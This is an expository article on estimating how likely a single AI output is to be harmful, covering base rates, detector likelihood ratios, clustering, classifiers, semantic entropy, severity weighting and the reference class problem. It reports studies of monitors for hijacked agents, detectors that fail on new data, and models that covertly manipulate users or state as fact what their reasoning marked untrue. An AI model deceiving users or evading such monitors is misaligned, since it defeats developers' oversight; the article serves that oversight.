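# Estimating the risk of a single AI output from a model's past outputs

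## What the risk of one output means

Estimating the risk of a single AI output means using a model's past outputs to estimate how likely one response is to be harmful. Insurers do something similar when they price one driver's policy from the accident records of many drivers. Developers need such estimates because models produce far more text than people can read. By mid-2025, ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At one minute per reply, a reviewer working an eight-hour day could read 480 replies, so reading every reply would have taken more than five million reviewers, nearly all of whom would have spent the day on harmless text. Developers therefore have to choose which outputs to read, and past outputs are one basis for that choice.

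### Terms

An output is one response or one completed run of actions by a model. Runs of actions come from agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or code editor to carry out a task, sometimes over hundreds of steps. The context is everything the model received before producing the output, including earlier turns of the conversation.

The population is the collection of past outputs from which a developer measures rates, and it nearly always includes only some of the model's outputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5-series models misbehaved in ChatGPT. They used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to learn from their data, and they excluded business accounts and conversations with file attachments, so their rates best describe the kinds of conversations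 they included.

A harm label is a judgment, by a person or an automated grader, of whether an output was harmful in a defined way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They found severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that the assistant confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information, in 0.076% of conversations. That figure counts whole conversations rather than single responses, and it measures potential harm because the researchers could rarely see what users went on to believe or do. A stricter definition would have given a lower rate for the same conversations.

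A grader, a model or procedure that assigns harm labels automatically, can be wrong. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, compared two language-model graders with human labels on 1,250 pairs of prompts and responses. When the graders flagged a response as harmful in some category, the human label matched only 23 to 39% of the time, and the graders caught 30 to 52% of the harms that people had found. The graders did far better on prompts. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of their grader's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, but this standard is looser because one level can separate moderate harm from severe.

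The base rate is the share of outputs in a population or group that are harmful. A risk score is any number a developer uses to order outputs by risk. It can be a probability, but a count of warning signs also works if outputs with more signs are harmful more often.

### A million outputs and a thousand readings

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 outputs from one model, 100 of them harmful, and its reviewers can read 1,000 outputs. The base rate of harmful outputs is 10 per 100,000.

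A rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for one kind of harm. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured 13.7 violations per 100,000 assistant turns for graphic violence, 11.4 for help with non-violent wrongdoing and 3.7 for self-harm. Other failures were much more common. About 322 times per 100,000 turns, the model stated something as fact that its own reasoning had marked as untrue. Automated graders labeled all of these failures. The figures are rates for categories of misbehavior and don't identify which turns went wrong. A large developer can also measure harms as rare as the one in the example. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, puts the limit of the method at about 1 in 200,000 messages, which is one-twentieth of the example's rate.

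If the reviewers pick their 1,000 outputs at random, the number of harmful ones they should expect to find is

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.1.$$

If the team reads 1,000 outputs at random, the expected number of harmful ones is 0.1, and the chance of finding at least one is $1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}$, or about 9.5%. The team would have to read about half a million outputs to find half of the harmful ones this way. If the team used a perfect score to choose the 1,000 outputs, it would find all 100 harmful ones, and the other 900 would be harmless. With a useful but imperfect score, it would find between 0.1 and 100 harmful outputs per 1,000 readings.

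### Four numbers that people call risk

The harm rate of a population is the simplest. Write $h(x;c)=1$ if output $x$, produced in context $c$, is harmful, and $h(x;c)=0$ if it is not. For $N$ outputs the harm rate is

$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(x_i;c_i),$$

which in the example equals 0.0001. It is the right number for guessing how many harmful outputs the next million will contain, if nothing changes. On its own it cannot put one output ahead of another in a review queue, because every member of the population gets the same value.

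Query risk belongs to a context. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of one) after another from a probability distribution, so the same context can produce different outputs on different occasions. The probability of any complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and adding up the probabilities of all the harmful ones gives the chance that this context leads to harm. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define it as

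$$Q(c)=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid c)}\left[h(x;c)=1\right],$$

where $p(\cdot\mid c)$ is the model's distribution over outputs in context $c$.

Their experiment illustrates how much risk can go undetected in a single output. They gave 313 plainly harmful requests from a public test set to five small open models that had gone through safety training. For each request, they took one output with random sampling switched off, then 10,000 with it on. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on the single output, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests over 10,000 samples. So for many requests the query risk was small but well above zero, and one try would almost never reveal it. These percentages come from requests chosen to be harmful, so they should not be applied to ordinary traffic.

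Query risk also depends on the exact wording. Angell and colleagues asked another model to rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick anyone. One question put to the model Phi-4, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, had an estimated query risk of about 5 in a trillion. A rewording with nearly the same meaning came out at 1.5 in a thousand. An estimate for one context may therefore be a poor guide to a context that a human reader would treat as identical. (How to estimate such small probabilities without drawing enormous samples is a problem of its own.)

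A population's expected harm rate is the mean of its contexts' query risks, and very different sets of query risks can have the same mean. The 100 harmful outputs in the example might come from a million contexts that each have a query risk of 0.0001. Or they might come from 1,000 contexts with a query risk of 0.1 each, while the other 999,000 are practically safe. In the first case, knowing every query risk would not help the reviewers choose which outputs to read. In the second, they could read the outputs from the 1,000 risky contexts and expect to find all 100.

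Output risk, the quantity in this section's title, is the probability that an output already produced is harmful, given what the developer knows about it:

$$\mathbb{P}\left(h(x;c)=1 \mid E\right),$$

where $E$ stands for the developer's evidence. The model has finished and the text will not change, so the uncertainty lies entirely with the developer, who has not read it. The number moves as the evidence grows. If the developer knows only that the output belongs to the population, its output risk is the base rate, 0.0001. If the developer knows the exact context and nothing about the reply, output risk equals query risk. Once the developer knows something about the reply itself, such as its length, its first line or a grader's flag, the two part company. After a careful person has read the whole thing, the probability is close to 0 or 1, with some doubt left over for cases where competent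 people disagree about the label.

Suppose a user asks a model for help with a deceptive email meant to extract someone's bank details. The model refuses in 98% of samples, and half of the remaining 2% are harmful, so the query risk is $0.02\times0.5=0.01$. Two replies to this request, one that opens with a refusal and one that opens with a subject line, have the same query risk because they share a context. A developer who ranked outputs by query risk would therefore rank them equally, even though the output risk is about zero for the refusal and about 0.5 for the other reply.

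It is just as easy to mistake a safe output for a safe query. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that an evaluator who sees a refusal learns that this output is safe, but not how much probability the model gives to harmful continuations of the same prompt. An evaluator needs the output risk to decide whether to withdraw a reply, and the query risk to judge what might happen when the next person sends the same request.

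Data from Hu and colleagues show that a description of the context can be a poor guide to the output. Annotators labeled each prompt and each response separately for severity, and 32 of the 141 harmful responses answered prompts rated safe. A rule that sent every response to a harmful prompt for review would have caught the other 109, but reviewers would have had to read roughly 850 of the 1,250 responses. Of those, 12.8% would have been harmful, barely more than the 11.3% in the whole collection. The comparison may well be unfair to context-based scores in real traffic, since the annotators wrote the prompts by hand to cover all severity levels and most of them were harmful. Prompt severity is also a much cruder measure than query risk.

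Expected harm brings in how bad the harm would be:

$$\text{expected harm}=\mathbb{P}(\text{harmful}\mid E)\times\text{average severity if harmful}.$$

An output with a 50% chance of a harm of size 1 has an expected harm of 0.5. An output with a 1% chance of a harm of size 1,000 has an expected harm of 10, so it should come first in the queue even though it is probably harmless.

The commercial filters described in Google's *Safety and content filters* score each response separately for the probability of harm and for its severity, and either score can be high while the other is low. With the default method in the programming interface, the filter blocks a response if either score reaches the customer's threshold, without multiplying the two. *Safety settings*, Google's guide for a related service, describes filters that act on probability alone. It gives the example of two sentences, one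 in which a robot punches the speaker and one in which it slashes them. The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, though a reader might well think the second is worse.

Multiplying probability by severity also requires severity numbers that are proportional to harm, which most scales don't provide. Hu and colleagues grade harm as Safe, Low, Medium or High and number the grades 0 to 3. These numbers rank the grades, but they don't imply that a High response does three times the damage of a Low one. A developer who wants to calculate expected harm has to decide how much worse each grade is. Even the ranking alone can change priorities. Of the 32 harmful responses to safe prompts, 29 were Low, 3 were Medium and none was High. Every High response in the collection answered a prompt that was already harmful, so the rule that looked so weak at finding harm would have missed none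 of them.

### What a developer does with a score

The obvious use of the score is to choose which outputs to review. The developer sorts the million outputs by score, and the reviewers read the top 1,000. Only the order matters, so they would read the same outputs if every score were doubled.

A developer can also delay an output until a person or a slower grader has checked it. This use depends on the size of the estimated probability, as well as on how the outputs rank. If a delay does damage $d$ and catching a harmful output prevents damage $L$, holding an output makes sense when its probability of harm exceeds $d/L$. If a harmful output does 5,000 times as much damage as a delay, the threshold is 0.0002, which is only twice the base rate in the example. A score that ranks outputs correctly but runs three times too high would then hold back many outputs unnecessarily. A developer can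 hold back a chat reply before anyone sees it, but by the time an agent has completed a run, some of its actions may already have taken effect.

The remaining use is deciding what to investigate. The developer wants to find the cause of harmful outputs, so query risk matters more than whether any one reply was harmful. A harmful output from a context with a query risk of 0.1 will recur about once in every ten times that someone sends that context, while one from a context with a query risk of one in a million may never recur. A context can deserve investigation even when its only recorded output is a refusal.

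How far a developer should trust the score depends on which group of past outputs supplies the rate, how much independent evidence supports it, which version of the model produced the outputs, and whether the developer has a test that could show the scores are wrong. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, their umbrella term for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions, in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those on software development, so the choice of group can change an estimate roughly tenfold. If one persistent user drew out 80 of the 100 harmful outputs, there is much less independent evidence than the count suggests. In several of the categories that Williams and colleagues tracked, the measured rate more than doubled from one release to the next. A developer who reads only the outputs with high scores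 will miss any harmful ones that scored low.

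## From group rates to a ranking of outputs

To rank outputs that share a base rate, a developer needs more evidence about each one. Bayes' rule determines how much that evidence should change the estimate.

### What a flag is worth

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that an output is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless:

$$\frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flag})}{\mathbb{P}(\text{harmless}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{harmful})}{\mathbb{P}(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{flag}\mid\text{harmful})}{\mathbb{P}(\text{flag}\mid\text{harmless})}.$$

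The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It is the number of times more often a detector flags harmful outputs than harmless ones.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of the 100 harmful outputs in the million and, by mistake, 1% of the harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90, so a flag raises the odds that an output is harmful from 1:9,999 to 90:9,999, which is a probability of about 0.9%. Counting gives the same answer, since the detector flags 90 harmful outputs and 9,999 harmless ones. A flagged output is about 90 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random from the million, but more than 99% of flags are false.

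The reviewers can read only 1,000 outputs, so they still have to choose among the flagged ones, and group rates help them do so. Suppose the million outputs fall into a riskier group with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a safer group with a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A flagged output in the riskier group has odds of 90 to 999, or a probability of about 8.3%. A flagged output in the safer group has a probability of about 0.09%.

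For the overall rate to remain 1 in 10,000, the riskier group must contain one-eleventh of the outputs, or about 91,000. The detector flags about 990 of them, and about 82 of those are harmful. Reviewers who can read 1,000 outputs would therefore find about 82 of the 100 harmful ones if they read these first. They should expect to find 9 if they instead read 1,000 random flagged outputs from either group, and 1 if they ignore the flags and read 1,000 random outputs from the riskier group.

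The absence of a flag is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. An unflagged output in the riskier group therefore has a probability of about 0.01% and ranks below a flagged output in the safer group. That order would reverse only if the odds in the two groups differed by a factor of more than about 900.

How accurate a detector appears can depend heavily on the base rate in its tests. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict unethical actions before they happen, counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are right when 8% of cases are bad. The 8% comes from the rate of malicious user queries, the closest available stand-in for the rate of misbehavior. Reaching 70% at that base rate requires a likelihood ratio of about 27. With the same likelihood ratio and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only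 about 1 flag in 370 would be right.

Multiplying a group's odds by a single likelihood ratio assumes that the detector makes mistakes equally often in every group, which may not be true. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors to recognize hijacked runs, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in text it reads. One detector flagged 77% of hijacked runs, 12% of ordinary harmless runs, and 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. The likelihood ratio of a flag was therefore about 6.5 against ordinary runs but only 2 against hard negatives.

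If harmless outputs in the example's riskier group, like the hard negatives, set off the detector 3.3 times as often as assumed, a flagged output in that group would have a 2.7% chance of being harmful instead of 8.3%. It would still rank far above a flagged output in the safer group, but a threshold for delaying outputs would be wrong by a factor of three.

Evidence from two detectors is harder to combine. If their mistakes are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two flags with likelihood ratios of 90 each would raise the risk of an output in the million from 0.01% to about 45%. But real detectors often react to the same things. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 assistant turns from 705 conversations and found that different psychological risk factors were detected in the same response more often than their separate rates would predict. This may be because harmful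 responses have several problems, in which case a second detection is real evidence, or because one phrase sets off several detectors, in which case a second detection adds little. A developer can tell these cases apart by checking how often the flags coincide on harmless outputs. Similarly, multiplying a group's odds by the result of a classifier that already uses the group as an input counts the group twice.

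### The harm rate of a cluster

The simplest score for an output is the harm rate of the group it belongs to. If a developer has labeled $n_g$ past outputs from group $g$ and found $k_g$ of them harmful, every new output in the group gets the score

$$s(x)=\frac{k_g}{n_g}.$$

In the collection that Hu and colleagues labeled, 47 of 189 sexual prompts (25%) received a sexually harmful response, compared with 24 of 329 hateful prompts (7%) that received a hateful one. A reviewer with time for only 189 responses would probably find more harmful ones by reading the responses to the sexual prompts. The score doesn't rank those 189 responses against each other.

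When nobody has sorted the outputs into categories, an algorithm can form the groups. A model first converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then picks $k$ starting points, assigns each text to its nearest point, moves each point to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. (How fine the groups should be, and what to do when a group has few labels, is a separate problem.)

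*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built for conversations with Claude. The system clusters summaries of the conversations, and a model then writes a title for each cluster. On 19,476 synthetic transcripts with known topics, it recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so clustering a million would cost far less than having people read them.

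Tamkin and colleagues also compared two automated measures of each cluster's harm. One was the average of the 1-to-5 "concern scores" that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the cluster's conversations, and the other was the share of those conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation across clusters was 0.71, which supports the ranking of clusters to the extent that one trusts the graders. It doesn't show that either measure can identify the harmful conversations within a cluster.

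The disagreements may be more useful than the correlation. The safety classifiers flagged harmless conversations about résumés, network programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

Clustering can also catch harm when each output looks normal on its own. In one cluster, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they led investigators to a coordinated scheme to abuse the service. Tamkin and colleagues say the system is not useful for catching a single extreme misuse. If a cluster of 5,000 chemistry lessons contains one recipe for a poison gas, the recipe and the lessons all get the same score of 1 in 5,000.

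A cluster rate also needs harmless outputs in the denominator. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) applied k-means twice to 51,693 simulated responses that made a user's crisis worse, producing 4 broad categories and 15 narrower clusters. About 30% of the responses fell into a "maladaptive support" category. This describes how the models went wrong, but it doesn't estimate how often a response of that kind is harmful, because the clusters contain only harmful responses. To estimate that rate, a developer would have to assign the harmless responses to the same clusters.

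### Classifiers trained on labeled outputs

A classifier can separate outputs within a group because it uses many features of each output. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, computes

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}=b+\sum_j w_j z_j(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the estimated probability of harm, the $z_j(x)$ are features such as the length of a run or the number of times an agent sent an email, and $b$ and the weights $w_j$ are numbers that training adjusts until the formula fits the labels as well as it can.

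Developers often train on a set with a much higher share of harmful examples than real traffic, because a sample of real traffic would include too few of them. The constant $b$ then reflects the wrong base rate. If half of the training examples were harmful but only 1 in 10,000 outputs in real traffic is, the developer has to subtract $\log 9{,}999\approx 9.2$ from $b$. An output to which the uncorrected classifier gave a 99% probability of harm then gets about 1%. The correction lowers the log odds of every output by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change.

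Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on 8,775 synthetic agent runs from the AgentDrift benchmark, which covers tasks such as email, banking and web browsing. They then tested the detectors on 831 attacked and 825 harmless runs. A logistic regression that used tool counts and ten features of the agent's behavior had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it ranked a random attacked run above a random harmless one 87.9% of the time. Because it ranked single runs, this result is direct evidence that a classifier can rank outputs.

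Even so, most alerts based on the ranking would be false. If 2% of runs contained attacks and the threshold were meant to catch 80% of those attacks, the classifier would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 runs, with about 12 false alerts for each true one. A neural network that processed the tool calls in sequence had an AUROC of 0.936 and raised about three false alerts for each true one, but it caught only 68% of attacks.

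A classifier that read the full text of each run had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, but only 0.520, close to chance, on AgentDojo, a different benchmark of hijacked agents. This was partly because it had learned how AgentDrift's creators generated the data. The token "2026" was its strongest sign that a run was harmless, because 74% of ordinary harmless training runs contained it and fewer than 5% of attacked runs did. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo runs better than chance.

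A monitor with no training on either benchmark did much better there. It uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set, and its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.93 with either of two underlying models. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model and attacks in 2% of runs, about a third of its alerts would be true on AgentDojo, but about 5% on AgentDrift. A developer therefore has to measure the likelihood ratio again for each new collection of runs.

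Harm that reads like ordinary text is hard for any classifier to detect. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) studied answers that covertly steer the user, for example toward a brand of car. The researchers wrote 400 prompts for each of ten kinds of manipulation and used two small models to produce answers, half of them manipulative. For several of the ten kinds, the performance of embedding-based classifiers collapsed when the same manipulation appeared in a new context. The classifiers also often flagged harmless answers that shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones.

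Larger models also made many errors as graders when they weren't told what kind of manipulation to look for. OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of them but flagged 66% of the harmless ones.

*Unknown Unknowns* also compares GPT-4.1 with the newer GPT-5.4 and treats the newer model as no better. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 10% of harmless answers, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1, but it missed 27% of manipulative ones, compared with 20%. A standard summary of the two kinds of error fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75, in a test where half of the answers were manipulative. The newer model may well be preferable for a developer with rare harms and few reviewers, because the likelihood ratio of its flags is about 7.3 instead of 4.2. Even so, if 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, an output that GPT-5.4 flags has only about a 7 in 10,000 chance of being harmful.

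### Distance from the usual outputs

Classifiers need labels, and a harm that nobody has seen before has none. An unusualness score avoids the need for labels by measuring how far an output lies from past ones. With $e(x)$ for the embedding of output $x$ and $N_k(x)$ for its $k$ nearest past outputs, a common version is

$$d(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(x)}\lVert e(x)-e(x_j)\rVert.$$

A cheaper version uses word frequencies. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a system for detecting fabricated statements, estimates the probability of each token $t$ in a reply as

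$$\hat p(t)=\frac{\text{count}(t)+1}{T+|V|},$$

where $T$ is the total number of tokens in the comparison texts and $|V|$ is the number of different ones. (It then adds together the probabilities of tokens with nearly the same meaning.) The token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. *SelfCheck-Eval* compares a reply with other sampled answers to the same query, but a developer could use past outputs as the comparison. In a million past tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, a word that occurred 99 times has a surprise of 9.3 and a word that never occurred has a surprise of 13.9. The unseen word might be the name of a nerve agent or the name of a village in Wales, and the score would be the same.

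By Bayes' rule, unusualness is evidence of harm only if harmful outputs are unusual more often than harmless ones. Suppose a developer flags outputs beyond a certain distance, and 1% of harmless outputs are flagged. If 30% of harmful outputs are flagged too, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 30. If only 1% of them are, the ratio is 1 and a flag is no evidence of harm.

Harms that are common and look normal are likely to fall in the second case. For example, a false statement that a model presents as fact, one of the more common failures in OpenAI's measurements, usually reads much like a true one. The problem grows with repetition, because each unnoticed harmful output joins the past outputs, where it is a close neighbor to the next one like it.

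Unusual but harmless outputs cause the opposite error. Abbasi and colleagues isolated this error by hiding the names of the tools in the test runs, which made the runs unfamiliar to the detectors without changing what the agents had done. With every name hidden, the share of harmless runs flagged rose from 19% to 66% for the logistic regression and from 4.5% to 74% for the network that read sequences of tool calls.

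The experiment shows that unfamiliarity alone can push harmless outputs up a ranking, although it doesn't test a distance score directly because these detectors are classifiers. When the logistic regression scored runs from a field of work whose tools were all new to it, the missing tool counts added a constant of 1.7 to 1.9 to the log odds. This multiplied the odds for every run by between five and seven, whether or not an attacker had hijacked it. The researchers largely prevented the false alarms by also hiding some tool names during training. A sequence network trained this way flagged between 5% and 7% of harmless runs, however many names they hid.

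How unusual an output is may therefore be a better guide to whether a developer should label it next than to whether it is harmful. Past harm labels are of little help in judging an output that is far from all the others.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

A developer can also send the model the same context several more times and check whether the answers agree. If a model makes up a date, it may well make up a different one on the next try.

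Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a score. Their procedure samples $N$ answers and puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. If $\hat p(C_k)$ is the share of answers in cluster $C_k$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE=-\sum_k \hat p(C_k)\log \hat p(C_k).$$

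Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.3. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the score had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the exact wording. The harm in this experiment and the ones that follow is factual error, so the results may not apply to other harms, such as dangerous instructions.

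Semantic entropy, like query risk, is a property of the context, so every answer to a question gets the same score. The model refuses the request for a deceptive email in 98% of samples, so ten fresh samples will all be refusals about 82% of the time. The entropy will therefore usually be 0, even when the developer is scoring one of the rare replies that comply, which may be harmful.

A score called CoCoA comes closer to output risk. It multiplies the model's uncertainty about one particular reply by that reply's average difference in meaning from the sampled alternatives:

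$$s(x)=u(x)\times\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\text{sim}(x,x_j)\bigr).$$

A reply that complies amid ten refusals would get a high value for the second factor.

Semantic entropy is less useful with more recent models, because they give the same answer more often when asked a question repeatedly. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 scores on seven sets of questions with four models, usually drawing ten answers per question. For between 39% and 99% of the questions that the models got wrong, depending on the question set, all the answers fell into a single cluster of meaning, so the entropy was exactly 0. With GPT-5.4, the original semantic entropy score had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62.

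Replacing the clusters with graded similarities between answers raised the range to between 0.54 and 0.77. A score based on the probabilities of individual tokens ranged from 0.56 to 0.81, and one version of CoCoA ranged from 0.58 to 0.77. The question sets were small, with at most 200 questions each, and on every set the best method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's.

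Consistency is also common outside tests of this kind. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) sent 270 prompts about security and privacy to five models ten times each. The share of prompts with consistent answers ranged from 90% for Qwen 3 to 97% for GPT 5.5 and Llama 4. A disagreement score does little to rank outputs whose repeated answers all agree, and most outputs may be of that kind. It also takes a lot of compute, since ten extra answers for each of a million outputs means generating ten million more. A developer would probably use it only on outputs that another score had already flagged.

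Errors that the model repeats every time are the hardest for this score to detect, and Farquhar and colleagues excluded them from their claims. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 more answers to each question that a model had answered wrongly, and separated the errors that recurred in all 15 from the rest. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on the errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on those that recurred every time, so for some models the wrong answers looked safer than the right ones. In two families of models, larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the consistent ones.

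Something similar can happen within one long answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026, preprint) compared the first fabricated claim in a run with the fabricated claims directly after it. In four small Qwen3 models, there were nearly four times as many later claims, but their semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower. Chakrabarti's explanation is that a false statement becomes part of the text the model continues from, so the model can build on it confidently.

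A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal activations of the model that wrote the answer, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.75–0.86 on consistent errors. Adding a classifier trained on the activations of a second model reading the same answer raised the range to 0.81–0.93. This method requires labeled errors for training and access to both models' activations.

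Combining several kinds of evidence seems to help more generally. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595, while the best run of a system combining it with 30 other features had 0.825. The system's designers made this comparison on their own benchmark.

### Ranking by expected harm

All of these scores are meant to rank the outputs most likely to be harmful first. Multiplying by severity can reverse the order. For example, a harmful output might do 1 unit of damage in the riskier group and 200 units in the safer one.

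| | Flagged outputs | Chance that a flagged output is harmful | Damage if harmful | Expected harm per flagged output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier group | 990 | 8.3% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Safer group | 9,099 | 0.09% | 200 | 0.18 |

Flagged outputs in the safer group now come first. The order changes once harm in the safer group is more than about 92 times as severe as harm in the other group, because 92 is the approximate ratio of the two probabilities.

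If the reviewers read 1,000 flagged outputs from the safer group, they should expect to find 0.9 harmful outputs, with about a 41% chance of finding none. They should still expect to catch 180 units of damage, compared with 82 units if they read the same number from the riskier group. A developer who judged the review by the number of harmful outputs found would conclude that the better ranking had failed.

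The result depends on the number assigned to each severity grade. In the labels from Hu and colleagues, 95 of the 141 harmful responses were of low severity, 39 of medium and 7 of high. If the grades are worth 1, 2 and 3 units, the high-severity responses account for 11% of the total harm. If they are worth 1, 10 and 100, the share is 59%. Reviewing only the responses to harmful prompts misses 23% of the harmful responses, which account for 18% of the harm with the first set of weights and 5% with the second.

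People and models agree fairly well about which of two harms is worse. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark about hazards from robots and other embodied agents, had two language models rate the severity of hazards from 1 to 10, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.94. Human judges agreed with the resulting order in 28 of 30 pairs, though the two hazards in each pair came from different severity levels, which made them easier to order. This agreement is only about order, but expected harm also depends on how many times worse one hazard is than another.

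Severity scores can also leave out probability altogether. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scores medical answers by the risky language they contain:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{\sum_p w_p\,n(p,x)}{1+\log(1+|x|)}.$$

Here $n(p,x)$ indicates whether phrase $p$ occurs in answer $x$, $w_p$ is a weight that Doshi set by hand, and $|x|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. Instructions to stop a medicine or go to an emergency room raise the score even when they are right, so correct advice to call an ambulance for chest pain counts as risky. The score roughly measures how much would be at stake if the answer were wrong. To estimate risk, a developer would have to multiply it by an estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong.

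Multiplying a likelihood rating by a severity rating can still rank outputs wrongly if both come from short scales. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the likelihood that advice will harm a particular user from 1 to 7 and the severity of the harm from 1 to 7. If someone multiplied the two, a negligible chance of the worst harm would score 1 × 7 = 7, and a moderate chance of a fairly minor harm would score 4 × 2 = 8. The minor harm would rank higher even if the worst harm were a million times as bad, because the highest severity rating is only seven times the lowest.

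OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) combines likelihood and severity in words, on a four-level scale from "negligible" to "high". Harm is negligible if it is extremely unlikely, and high if the worst case is severe. An extremely unlikely catastrophe fits both definitions, so its rank on the scale is unclear.

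## Which past outputs to compare with

A group's harm rate can move an output up or down the review queue, but every output belongs to many groups. Suppose an agent has scanned a hospital's computer network for security weaknesses, and the developer wants to know how likely the run is to have done something harmful. The harm rate may differ between past network scans, past outputs for hospitals, and all of the model's past outputs.

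### The reference class problem

An output's reference class is the group of past outputs whose harm rate a developer uses to estimate its risk. The logician John Venn raised the question of how to choose such a class in the nineteenth century, when he asked how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, was to live to sixty-one. Smith belonged to two groups, fifty-year-old Englishmen and tuberculosis patients, which had very different chances of surviving. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class.

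Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, state the problem formally, adapting a definition by the philosopher Alan Hájek. They assume that an observer can measure rates in large classes but can't observe the probability for an individual. Applied to outputs, the problem arises for an output $x$ if it belongs to two classes $S_1$ and $S_2$, neither class contains the other, and

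$$\mathbb{P}(\text{harmful}\mid S_1)\neq\mathbb{P}(\text{harmful}\mid S_2).$$

A trained classifier has the same problem. Roth and Tolbert point out that training a model amounts to finding groups automatically. For example, a logistic regression gives the same score to all outputs whose weighted features add up to the same total. With different features, it would group the outputs differently.

Roth and Tolbert illustrate the problem with a version of the "gatecrasher" case. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 10 paid. Ten attendees are Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he got in without paying is 99% if we compare him with all attendees, 33% if we compare him with the Canadians and 10% if we compare him with the Scouts.

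In this example, we can tell by counting that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one was both a Scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is both. If 20 people had paid, counting would not give the answer, and we would be left with three conflicting rates.

### The candidates for one output

The hospital scan raises the same difficulty. Suppose the developer has labeled a million past outputs, 100 of them harmful, and no hospital has asked for a network scan before.

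| Past outputs used for comparison | Number | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same context | 0 | 0 | unknown |
| Similar contexts (scan requests in nearly the same words) | 200 | 1 | 1 in 200 |
| Same task (all network scans) | 50,000 | 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same kind of customer (hospitals) | 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Same model version | 400,000 | 30 | 1 in 13,000 |
| All outputs | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

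The highest rate in the table is 250 times the lowest, and each candidate has its own weakness.

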